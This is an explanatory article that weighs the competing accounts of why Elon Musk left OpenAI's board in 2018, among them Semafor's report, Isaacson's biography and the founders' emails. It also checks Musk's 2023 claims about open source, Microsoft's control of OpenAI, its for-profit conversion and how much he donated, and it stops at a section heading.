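# How Elon Musk's 2018 exit from OpenAI became public: Semafor, Isaacson's biography and Musk's own claims in 2023

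## What was the public told when Musk left OpenAI in 2018?

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his board seat might come to conflict with the growing AI work at Tesla, the carmaker he runs. This explanation went largely unchallenged for five years. Then, in March 2023, the news site Semafor reported that Musk had left after trying and failing to take charge of OpenAI himself. In September, his biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had tried to fold the lab into Tesla. During those months, Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying the purpose for which he had funded it.

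### The founding promises

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated goal was to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). Musk co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at Google, became research director. Nine backers had together committed $1 billion, among them Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years.

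The $1 billion pledge was Musk's idea, at least as a headline figure. In an email from before the launch, made public years later and included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he asked for a number much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and offered to cover whatever the other donors did not. The nonprofit received only a fraction of the pledge, according to tax records cited by Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a feature for Fortune.

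The announcement doesn't mention Google, although rivalry with Google was a large part of the reason for the lab. Kahn traces the plan to a private dinner that Altman hosted at a hotel in Menlo Park in July 2015, with Musk and Brockman among the guests. Everyone there thought it was possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Google had bought DeepMind, the London lab that Altman and Musk thought most likely to build AGI first. The guests met to discuss a rival lab that would keep Google from having a monopoly.

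The other half of the pitch was sharing research, and the exact wording matters because Musk later based a grievance on it. OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. This did not commit it to releasing everything. Kahn, writing seven years later, described it as a promise to make all of the lab's technology open source, meaning that anyone may use, inspect and change the code. The surviving texts also differ slightly. In the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's website the same sentence ends at "as possible". Readers of the launch-day copy would have seen at least a hint of a safety exception.

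Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, nobody could "take over" by buying it. Whoever buys most of the voting shares in an ordinary company can usually choose its directors, but a nonprofit has no shares or owners. Its board runs it, normally appoints the chief executive, and must use its assets for its stated purpose. To control OpenAI in 2017 or 2018, a person would have needed either the top job and enough support on the board, or the founders' consent to move the work into a new company that had shares. A big donor has leverage over a lab that depends on his money, but donating doesn't give him votes on its board.

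### The notice of 20 February 2018

OpenAI disclosed Musk's departure in a short notice headed "OpenAI supporters". OpenAI (2018) first welcomed new donors, including the video game developer Gabe Newell, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and two Olympic athletes. It added that Hoffman was significantly increasing his contribution and that three people were becoming advisers. At the end of the paragraph, it said that Musk would leave the board but "will continue to donate and advise the organization". Its one-sentence explanation was that, as Tesla became more focused on AI, "this will eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon".

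In its notice, OpenAI described a conflict between Musk's two roles only as something that might arise in the future. It mentioned no disagreement and did not quote Musk. In the next paragraph, it said it was broadening its base of funders for a "next phase" in which it would spend much more on staff and computing power. It did not connect this need for money to the departure of Musk, a founding donor. The board now consisted of Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky, and OpenAI planned to add another director soon.

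Reporters repeated OpenAI's explanation. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018), published in Fortune, quoted the sentence about Tesla and linked it to the company's work on self-driving cars. The BBC's *Elon Musk quits AI ethics research group* took the reason from OpenAI's post and added that Musk would continue to donate and advise. Neither story includes a competing explanation or a source inside the lab.

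A few writers found the stated reason weak. Vice's *Elon Musk Steps Down From Open Source AI Group* said it was unclear why Musk foresaw a conflict in 2018 but not two years earlier. That was a fair question, since Tesla was already working on automated driving when he helped found the lab. In *Elon Musk steps down from OpenAI board to dodge “potential future conflict”*, published by the trade site ITPro, Martin called the news "a small footnote" to an announcement about donors and considered it debatable how focused Tesla really was on AI.

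Fred Lambert went furthest in explaining the conflict, in Electrek's *Elon Musk leaves Open AI’s board due to potential conflict*. He reasoned that Tesla would gain little from what Musk learned on the board, because OpenAI published its work, and he thought recruiting was the likelier problem. Musk knew who the lab's best researchers were, and Tesla had hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy, the year before. This was Lambert's own guess, and he cited no source. But Semafor, in the article that revealed Musk's bid for control of OpenAI, acknowledged "some truth" to the rivalry over talent and also pointed to Karpathy. The official reason therefore had some basis, though it could still have left out the more important one, the bid for control.

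### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first billion

Musk's later complaints rest mostly on two things OpenAI did in 2019, after he left. On 11 March it announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of its staff. OpenAI (2019) said the reason was money, because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and the lab would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and salaries. A nonprofit can accept gifts but cannot offer investors a share of the proceeds.

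OpenAI called its solution a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the original nonprofit. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors also had to sign an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. No very large investor had yet tested these safeguards.

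In the announcement, OpenAI said that Musk had left the board in February 2018 and was "not formally involved" with the new company, and thanked him for "all his past help". OpenAI gave no reason for his exit and no longer mentioned continued donations or advice.

Four months later, on 22 July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a multiyear partnership with OpenAI and a $1 billion investment. OpenAI (2019) added the same day that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two would develop supercomputing technology together. Within two days, Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the deal with OpenAI's founding in 2015. The group had set out to show that giant corporations need not control powerful technology, and it had now taken $1 billion from one of the most valuable of them.

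Musk left thirteen months before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company and seventeen months before the Microsoft deal. Neither can be the reason he left, whatever the founders had been discussing in private.

### What leaked out before 2023

Musk was the first to complicate the official explanation. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news. That weekend Musk distanced himself from the lab on Twitter. Gismatullin (2019), in *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX*, reported for Bloomberg that Musk had to deal with "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at his companies and had not been closely involved with OpenAI for more than a year. Musk also wrote that he "didn’t agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do".

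Bloomberg's headline has Musk leaving to focus on Tesla and SpaceX, while the opening sentence of its short report has him leaving over disagreements about OpenAI's development. He didn't say what the disagreements were, and his words could fit a dispute over who should run the lab, its research priorities or publishing. He also said in mid-February 2019 that he had not been closely involved for a year, which goes back to about the time of his exit. This suggests that he did little of the advising OpenAI had promised on his behalf.

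Musk sounded friendly for a while. Brown notes in *OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk says secretive A.I. firm 'should be more open'* that he congratulated OpenAI in August 2018 when its software beat human players at a video game. His tone changed in February 2020, when MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Karen Hao. She had spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and others in the field. Her main charge was that competition and the constant need for funding had eroded the lab's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration, and that it had become preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff.

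In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion among members of the effective altruism movement, one participant agreed with the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati that Hao's article had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit". Another replied that its main criticisms were reasonable, since people will expect openness from an organisation that calls itself OpenAI. Hao's evidence, much of it from people who insisted on anonymity, concerns how the lab had changed. Her criticism is about culture and money, and whether it is right does not depend on what happened between Musk and the other founders.

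Musk responded to the article on Twitter, writing that OpenAI "should be more open" and that he had no control over it and only limited insight into it. Brown also found him replying to a months-old post in which someone had asked whether the nonprofit was relying on early goodwill to quietly become a for-profit. Musk called these "reasonable concerns". He also wrote that his confidence in Dario Amodei on safety was "not high". Amodei was then OpenAI's research director and later co-founded the rival company Anthropic. Some later reports presented the remark about Amodei as Musk's view of OpenAI as a whole.

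In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a more powerful successor to GPT-2, though outside developers could still use the model through OpenAI's own service. Musk wrote that this was "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". CNN (2020) reported his criticism and repeated the earlier explanation that he had left in 2018 because of a potential future conflict, although Musk had acknowledged a disagreement a year and a half before.

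At the end of 2022, when ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, Mollman (2022) still gave Tesla's AI work as the reason for Musk's exit in *Elon Musk’s history with OpenAI*. The article also quoted a new post in which Musk said that OpenAI had started as open source and nonprofit and that "Neither are still true", a complaint he kept making through 2023.

No report from before March 2023 that Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI has turned up, though one of the longer features or books on the period may contain one. The press coverage from 2018 onwards attributes his exit only to a conflict of interest, his workload as a chief executive or an unspecified disagreement. Kahn's feature of 25 January 2023, published two months before Semafor's article, is the most telling example because he was in a good position to hear more. He quoted Brockman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reconstructed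 the 2015 dinner, and had seen confidential documents setting out the company's losses and the terms of Microsoft's latest investment. Yet he gave Musk's exit a single sentence, which said that Musk left the board citing the demands of running SpaceX and, above all, Tesla.

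## What did Musk accuse OpenAI of in 2023, and was he right?

By the end of 2022, Musk had complained in scattered posts that OpenAI was no longer open or a nonprofit. Between February and May 2023, he expanded these complaints into an accusation that also covered Microsoft's influence and his own donations, and he repeated it on national television. Parts of the accusation were accurate, but others were factually wrong, and he claimed to have donated more than twice the sum he later swore to in court.

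### Four statements and a private apology

On 17 February 2023, weeks after Microsoft agreed to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had been created as an open-source nonprofit to counterbalance Google, but had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". He added, "Not what I intended at all." The post appears in full in Prakash (2023), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*.

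Altman answered privately the next day. Their texts came out in Musk's later lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reprints them. Altman called Musk his hero, said he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him, and told him that the public attacks really hurt. He admitted that OpenAI had got some things wrong, but thought it had kept Google, or anyone else, from gaining sole control of AGI. Musk apologised and said he had not wanted to cause pain, but defended the attacks by saying that "the fate of civilization" was at stake. Altman agreed about the stakes and asked what OpenAI should do differently, but said he couldn't see how attacks on Twitter helped. He ended by promising that OpenAI would not hurt Tesla by hiring its staff, so competition for researchers still caused tension five years after Musk left the board.

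Musk criticized OpenAI again within a month. On 15 March, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote that he was confused about how a nonprofit to which he had donated about $100 million had become a for-profit with a $30 billion "market cap". "If this is legal, why doesn’t everyone do it?" he asked, in a post quoted by Mollman (2023) in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. NDTV reported further posts that month in which he said that he had given "the first $100 million" and had no ownership or control. He also said that Microsoft had access to everything, including the model weights, the numbers that a trained model runs on.

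By this time he had a competing interest, having registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, according to *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune. The story covers his interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, which aired on 17 April. "I came up with the name and the concept," Musk said of OpenAI, and he lamented that it was now close to Microsoft and no longer a nonprofit. He was more careful about Microsoft this time, saying that it had a very strong say in OpenAI, if not direct control.

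Musk gave the best-known version of his accusation on 16 May, in an interview with David Faber of the business channel CNBC (2023). He compared OpenAI to an organisation that you fund to save the Amazon rainforest, but that becomes a lumber company, chops down the trees and sells them. "That doesn’t seem legal," he added. Faber asked whether Musk should have got some control in return for his money. "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," Musk replied. He didn't mention that he had tried to get control, as Semafor had reported two months earlier.

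### Was OpenAI meant to be open source?

OpenAI had become more closed by 2023, selling access to its leading models but keeping the models themselves private. Altman did not deny this when he answered Musk on Kara Swisher's podcast in March. Prakash reported him as saying that, to prevent "havoc", OpenAI had decided not to make all its technology freely available, but that it still offered wide access to its tools.

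It is more doubtful that Musk had intended anything else. He told Faber that the name refers to open source. But in January 2016, weeks after the launch, Sutskever had explained the name differently in an email to him. Sutskever wrote that as the founders got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published the exchange as proof that he had understood this all along.

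Sutskever's email is good evidence against Musk's "Not what I intended at all", though slightly weaker than OpenAI's excerpt makes it look. The excerpt stops mid-sentence. In the rest of the sentence, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, because it would help with recruiting. He wanted to share less later for safety reasons. He was responding to an article about the risk that published research would help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous AI.

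So Musk agreed with a plain statement that OpenAI's science need not stay open, and accepted that OpenAI would one day hold back research because it was dangerous. His one-word reply is weak evidence of how carefully he had thought it over. He also did not accept, in that email, holding research back for money, and by 2020 OpenAI had a commercial reason to do so because it had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft.

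### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

Musk's phrase "effectively controlled by Microsoft" runs together funding, dependence and legal control, and he was on much firmer ground with the first two.

By the end of 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023), the January deal entitled Microsoft to almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment, up to a fixed cap. It did not receive ordinary shares. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's cloud computing to train and run its models. Musk told CNBC that Microsoft had rights to the software, the weights and everything else needed to run the system, and could "cut off" OpenAI at any point. His claim about cutting off OpenAI is unproven, but Microsoft's computers and its rights to the technology gave it plenty of leverage even without votes.

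Legally, though, Microsoft did not control OpenAI. "Microsoft doesn't even have a board seat on us," Altman said on the podcast. After the CNBC interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Musk's claim "factually not correct" and described his company's interest as non-controlling, Business Today (2023) reported. Both men had an obvious reason to say so, but the corporate documents support them. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article from a Columbia Law School blog, Microsoft was a minority owner of one subsidiary, and the nonprofit's board controlled that subsidiary and every other OpenAI entity through a company set up for the purpose.

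Altman was correct about the board seat, but he left out a link between OpenAI and Microsoft. Reid Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original donors, had been a director of both until he left OpenAI's board on 3 March 2023, two weeks after Musk's post. Hoffman did not represent Microsoft on OpenAI's board, and one director could not have outvoted the rest.

The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 tested how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. Fortune (2023) pointed out that weekend that no investor, including Microsoft, had a say in hiring or firing the chief executive. But many employees had reason to leave unless Altman came back, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Microsoft's readiness to do so helped make the dismissal impossible to sustain, and the board reinstated him within days.

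The most careful outside judgement is from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British merger regulator, which spent more than a year on the question. According to the CMA's summary, UK law distinguishes between "material influence" over a company's policy, "de facto" control of that policy, and full legal control. Musk's phrase "effectively controlled" is close to de facto control. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA found that Microsoft's influence had not risen to that level. It did find "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Musk's wording went too far, though he had reason to worry about Microsoft's power.

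### Had a nonprofit become a $30 billion company?

A "market cap" is the total value of a company's shares at their stock exchange price, and OpenAI had no shares on any exchange. The $30 billion was a private valuation, as Mollman noted, and it applied to the business, not the nonprofit.

The nonprofit created the capped-profit company in 2019 and still governed it in 2023, so it had not turned into a business itself. "Maximum-profit" was also wrong because investors' returns were capped, although the earliest investors would reach their cap of 100 times their investment only if the company was spectacularly successful.

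Musk was more accurate about where the work had gone. Most of the staff and research had moved from the nonprofit to the company. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page of the nonprofit's tax returns, shows that the nonprofit's spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 and $1.3 million in 2022. By the end of 2022 the nonprofit had $18.6 million in net assets and did very little itself, though it had formal authority over a business that investors would soon value at $30 billion.

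Musk also made the complaint to Altman privately, which suggests he meant it. In a text listed in The Tech Emails Files, he said he was "disturbed" by a $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". His description fits OpenAI better now than it did in 2023, because in October 2025 the company replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, which can rise in value without limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, though, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

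### How much did Musk give?

Musk has given at least three figures for his donations to OpenAI, each lower than the one before. In March 2023 he said about $100 million. In May he told CNBC that he wasn't sure of the exact number but it was "on the order of $50 million". In April 2026 he testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he gave that answer only after the judge told him to respond to the question.

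The sworn figure fits the other evidence best. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The Tribune reported that the news site TechCrunch searched tax and state filings in May 2023 and could trace only about $15 million to him. The $15 million is best read as a minimum, because American charities do not normally have to name their donors publicly, so a search of filings will miss gifts.

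The tax returns rule out "the first $100 million". Contributions from all donors came to $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017 and $49.9 million in 2018, the year Musk left the board. The total was $96.9 million, so even if every dollar had been his, he would not have reached $100 million by then. By the end of 2021 the total was about $133 million, close to what OpenAI's two figures imply.

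OpenAI's lawyers compared the $38 million with the $1 billion pledge of 2015, which Musk had offered to top up himself. "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes," he conceded in court, according to AIChief's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, which reposts live coverage by The Verge. He gave less than 4% of that, and said this was because he had lost trust in the team.

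The words "up to" matter in that sentence. OpenAI had not expected to need most of the billion for years, so Musk did not break a promise just because he had paid only $38 million by the time he left. The $100 million claim is harder to excuse because it described money he had already given, and it was more than two and a half times the actual amount.

Musk replied in court that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, including the name. "Without me, it would not exist," he said. Altman himself had told him much the same in the texts of February 2023. On CNBC, Musk also took credit for recruiting Sutskever, whom he called the linchpin of OpenAI's success. His claim to have "donated" $100 million was still wrong, since he gave $38 million, but cash alone understates his part in getting the lab started.

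### Did others profit from a charity?

Musk's best argument is that donors paid for a charity's first researchers and early work, got no stake in return, and then saw a company take over most of the staff and research. The company's investors and employees stood to make fortunes, and some of that money would have gone to the donors had they been investors. This argument does not depend on the size of Musk's gift or on Microsoft. Musk's lawyer told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity", and Musk called himself "a fool" for funding it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk testified that he did not object to for-profit AI companies as such, only to making one out of a nonprofit, which he called "having your cake and eating it too" in testimony quoted by Bloomberg.

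OpenAI answers that its mission needed more capital than any charity could raise. It wrote that the founders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take enormous computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit's tax returns make this believable. In 2018, its best year for donations, it raised just under $50 million and spent slightly more than it took in. Even the full $1 billion pledge would not have lasted a year at the rate OpenAI expected to spend. Musk held the same view at the time. He had taken part in the founders' talks about a for-profit in 2017, and in December 2018 he emailed them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

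That is a convincing reason to bring in investors, but it doesn't settle how much they or the staff should gain from work that began with donations. The rainforest comparison doesn't settle this either. The lumber company destroys what its donors wanted to save, whereas Musk and OpenAI disagree about whether a commercial OpenAI defeats its purpose. Musk told CNBC that the profit motive in AI was potentially dangerous, but the company he was then setting up also became a for-profit. Asked in court whether his company carried the same safety risk, he said yes.

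The charity still owned a large share of the company after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The foundation held 26%, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what all donors had given by the end of 2021. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

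## What did Semafor and Isaacson report, and on whose word?

Musk's complaints prompted the first report that he had tried to take over OpenAI. Reed Albergotti (2023), who co-wrote Semafor's technology newsletter, told subscribers that Musk's posts about OpenAI becoming a for-profit "got me thinking, and then reporting". His story appeared on 24 March 2023, nine days after Musk's "market cap" post.

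### Semafor's claims

According to Albergotti, Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google. He offered to fix this by taking control of the lab and running it himself. Altman and the other founders, including Brockman, refused. A power struggle followed, and Musk then left the board. Albergotti found in tax documents that Altman added the title of president that year.

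Musk gave a speech at OpenAI's offices around the time he left, mostly about the potential conflict with Tesla. Most employees took it badly and didn't entirely believe him. Albergotti accepted that OpenAI and Tesla were competing for researchers and never called the conflict-of-interest explanation false, but he reported that few people at OpenAI thought it was why Musk was leaving. His report is good evidence of what the staff believed, but weaker evidence of Musk's motive, because he didn't say how many of them knew about Musk's offer to take over.

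Albergotti also reported that Musk had promised roughly $1 billion over a period of years and stopped paying after he left, although OpenAI had announced that he would keep donating. Semafor described the $1 billion both as a joint pledge by the founding donors and as Musk's own promise. Both descriptions can be true, because Musk had offered to cover whatever the others did not. But a promise of "up to" a billion is less definite than the "massive planned donation" on which Albergotti said Musk reneged. Albergotti also put Musk's gifts so far at $100 million, the figure Musk had just posted, which was far too high.

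Albergotti also concluded in his newsletter that Musk, by cutting off his money, had helped cause the for-profit turn he was now criticising. This is partly fair, because losing its most prominent donor made OpenAI's need for investors more urgent, though it would have needed them anyway.

### Eight unnamed people

Albergotti spoke to eight people "familiar with the inside story" and named none of them, explaining that many people in the technology industry are afraid of Musk's wrath. That is a believable reason, but without names readers can't judge who was present when Musk made his offer, who heard about it later and who had a reason to favour Altman. At least one source probably knew Altman well, because the story includes what Altman told people about why he took no stake in the new company.

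Albergotti attributed several claims to "people familiar with the matter", including the remark about Google, the power struggle and the stopped payments. He didn't say how many people supported each claim, so all eight may have described the offer to take over, or only two or three.

OpenAI declined to comment. Musk didn't answer Semafor's request for comment, but that Friday he tweeted "I'm sure it will be fine" with a picture of the puppet Elmo despairing that AI was now in the hands of "a ruthless corporate monopoly". Neither response was a denial. Shivon Zilis, the mother of Musk's twins, didn't reply either. The technology site The Information had reported the day before that she had stepped down from OpenAI's board.

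Semafor put the reporter's opinion under a separate heading, "Reed's view". Albergotti argued there that the dispute had little to do with OpenAI's for-profit status. In his view, Musk had left what became the hottest company in technology and was stung by its success. Albergotti attributed the quarrel to ego, power and Musk's "genuine desire to safely usher in the era of artificial intelligence", and added that Musk might think only he could do it.

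This was Albergotti's interpretation, which he did not attribute to his sources. Some of his reporting supports it. People familiar with the matter told him that Musk was furious when ChatGPT became popular, and Musk cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data a month after ChatGPT's launch. But Musk's private complaint to Altman about OpenAI's valuation suggests that the money bothered him more than Albergotti acknowledged.

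### How the story spread

Other outlets repeated the claims within hours. Business Insider's *Elon Musk reportedly left OpenAI's board in 2018* (2023) credited Semafor, as did Prakash in Fortune. Prakash sought comment, but OpenAI declined again and she could not reach Musk. Gizmodo's *Elon Reportedly Pulled Out of OpenAI* relied on Semafor's unnamed sources and added no reporting of its own on the exit.

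The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Three days later, Tech Newsday's *Musk's failed takeover attempt caused his departure from OpenAI* (2023) cited Semafor for the view that Musk's exit "was not due to" a wish to avoid a conflict with Tesla. Semafor had not gone that far. None of these four articles independently confirmed the claim, so together they count as one report.

Some of the coverage, including Fortune's and Gizmodo's, paired Semafor's account of the power struggle with remarks Altman had made the day before on the podcast *On With Kara Swisher*. He called Musk "a jerk" with a style that he wouldn't want for himself, but also said "I think he does really care" and described Musk as very stressed about the future of humanity. Altman was responding to Musk's public attacks on OpenAI, though the pairing could make his remarks look like a response to the power struggle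 story. OpenAI still would not discuss the takeover.

### Isaacson's three sentences

Isaacson's biography, *Elon Musk*, came out on 12 September 2023, six days after Time published an adapted excerpt. The excerpt, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), covers the exit in three sentences. It traces the 2018 break to Musk's wish to build AI inside his own businesses and says he had urged Altman to make OpenAI part of Tesla. The OpenAI team rejected the idea, and Altman became president and started a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors.

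The book has a little more, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk wanted to merge OpenAI and Tesla in 2018* (2023). Isaacson wrote that Musk thought OpenAI was falling behind Google, a worry Semafor had also reported. He also quoted Altman, who said that he and his colleagues had realised Tesla would become an AI company and compete with them for talent. Some of the team were angry, Altman said, "but I fully understood what was happening". His remark is valuable because neither Semafor's story nor Time's excerpt quotes anyone by name on why Musk left. It also gives the conflict-of-interest explanation some support from a man who had every reason to mention a takeover attempt instead.

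Isaacson wrote more about a meeting in February 2023. Musk "summoned" Altman to Twitter, which Musk then owned, and asked him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. He challenged Altman to explain how a nonprofit funded by donations could legally become a for-profit that might make millions. Altman tried to show that it was legitimate and insisted that he was not a shareholder. He then offered Musk shares in the new company, and Musk declined.

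If this is right, Musk turned down a chance to share in the profits, which fits his claim that he objected to the conversion itself. But Isaacson did not say how large a stake Altman offered or why Musk refused it, and a small stake would have given him no say in how OpenAI was run. Isaacson did not say in the excerpt who told him about the meeting.

In his next sentence, Isaacson writes that Musk turned to "a barrage of attacks on OpenAI". It is hard to check whether the attacks followed the meeting without an exact date for it, and Musk had been criticising OpenAI in public since 2020. Isaacson's statement that the attacks pained Altman is better supported, because Altman told Musk so that February in texts reprinted by Internal Tech Emails.

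### Two years at Musk's side

Antonio Gracias, an investor and old friend of Musk's, put Isaacson and Musk in touch by phone. Isaacson told the Economic Club that he asked to spend one week a month by Musk's side for two years. He told Apple News that he also set the condition that Musk would not read the book in advance or have any control over it. Isaacson was somewhat surprised when Musk agreed.

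This access gave Isaacson first-hand evidence of the events of 2023. That March, Musk asked him to come to Austin because he had things to discuss that "can only be done in person". At Zilis's house, they left their phones inside, and Musk explained beside the pool why he was starting an AI company. In Time, Isaacson introduced Zilis as an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and as Musk's intellectual companion on AI. He did not mention that she had also been a director of OpenAI.

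Isaacson's access to Musk was less useful for describing the exit, because he began shadowing him about three years after it. He had to rely on people's memories and any records they showed him, and he spent more time with Musk than with anyone else.

Isaacson had already misunderstood Musk about a more recent event. He wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the service was already off there and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted the correction days before the book went on sale, and Fortune (2023) reported that the episode had hurt Isaacson's reputation. "I made a mistake in thinking he turned it off that night," he said in GeekWire's *Is Elon Musk calculated or crazed*. Musk had told him that night that he was not allowing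 Ukraine to use Starlink for the attack, and Isaacson wrongly inferred that he had just turned it off.

TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Is ‘Too Close to His Subject,’ Reviewers Say* quotes Will Oremus of The Washington Post, who worried more broadly that Isaacson's "heavy reliance on Musk as a primary source" had kept him too close to his subject. Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times called it "the book Musk would have written himself". According to Newser's *All the Problems With Isaacson's Musk Biography*, Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge gave several examples of apparent factual errors and ignored criticism. Swisher, however, did not find the portrait flattering and thought Musk came across as "a petty jerk".

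The OpenAI passage leans towards Musk in what it leaves out, although these criticisms are not about that passage. In Time's excerpt, Isaacson did not mention an attempt by Musk to run OpenAI or the donations that Musk stopped. He left out more in the GeekWire interview, where he said only that Musk decided "he's got to do it on his own at Tesla" and broke with Altman, and did not mention anyone turning Musk down.

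The Tesla proposal fits poorly with Musk's complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, since Tesla is a for-profit carmaker. A biographer too close to Musk would have had little reason to invent it, which makes the claim more credible even without a named source.

In April 2026, Isaacson discussed the feud again on CNBC, recalling that he had watched Musk go into "demon mode" whenever Musk spoke of feeling betrayed by Altman, according to Webull's *Elon Musk's Biographer Explains How Sam Altman Triggered Elon's 'Demon Mode'*. Isaacson is a good witness to that anger because he saw it himself. But he saw it after OpenAI had set up the capped-profit company and taken Microsoft's money, so it is weak evidence of what Musk felt when he left in 2018.

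### Control of OpenAI or absorption into Tesla?

The accounts agree that Altman and his colleagues rejected a proposal from Musk, but they describe the proposal differently.

| | Semafor | Isaacson |
|---|---|---|
| What Musk proposed | To take control of OpenAI and run it himself | To fold OpenAI into Tesla |
| His motive | OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google | He wanted to develop AI at his own companies; the book adds that he thought OpenAI was behind Google |
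| Date | Early 2018 | 2018 |
| Money | He stopped a planned donation of roughly $1 billion | The excerpt has nothing about stopped donations |
| Sources | Eight unnamed people | Access to Musk and an interview with Altman, but no named source in the excerpt for the proposal |

The control bid that Semafor described could have left OpenAI a separate organisation with Musk in charge. The Tesla proposal would have made it part of a listed company, whose shareholders would have had a claim on any profits from its work. Because Musk ran Tesla, that plan would also have put him in charge of OpenAI, and a source could easily describe it as a takeover. The accounts are therefore compatible, and Musk could have made both proposals.

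The New York Times came closest to confirming Semafor's story in 2023. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) cited four unnamed people who said that Musk had planned in late 2017 to take control of OpenAI from Altman and the other founders. They said he would then have turned it into a commercial operation that worked with Tesla and relied on supercomputers the carmaker was developing. The four may have been among Semafor's eight sources, so their accounts were not necessarily independent confirmation, but the reporters interviewed more than 80 people for the article.

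Their sources also said that Musk had wanted to make OpenAI commercial himself, more than a year before it announced the capped-profit company. Semafor had not reported this, and it is missing from Isaacson's excerpt.

Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, excerpted by Big Think, describes the control bid and the Tesla proposal as alternatives. Musk would either take a majority stake and run OpenAI alongside his other companies, or fold it into Tesla. A timeline OpenAI published after Musk sued puts the control bid in autumn 2017 and the Tesla proposal in January 2018. By those dates, Semafor's "early 2018" fits the Tesla proposal better, and Semafor's sources may have treated the two as one.

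## Do the emails and sworn testimony bear these accounts out?

The founders' emails show that Musk made both proposals, but he made his bid for control in September 2017, months earlier than Semafor reported. By that November, Brockman had written in his private notes that "we want him out", which neither Semafor nor Isaacson had reported.

### How the records came out

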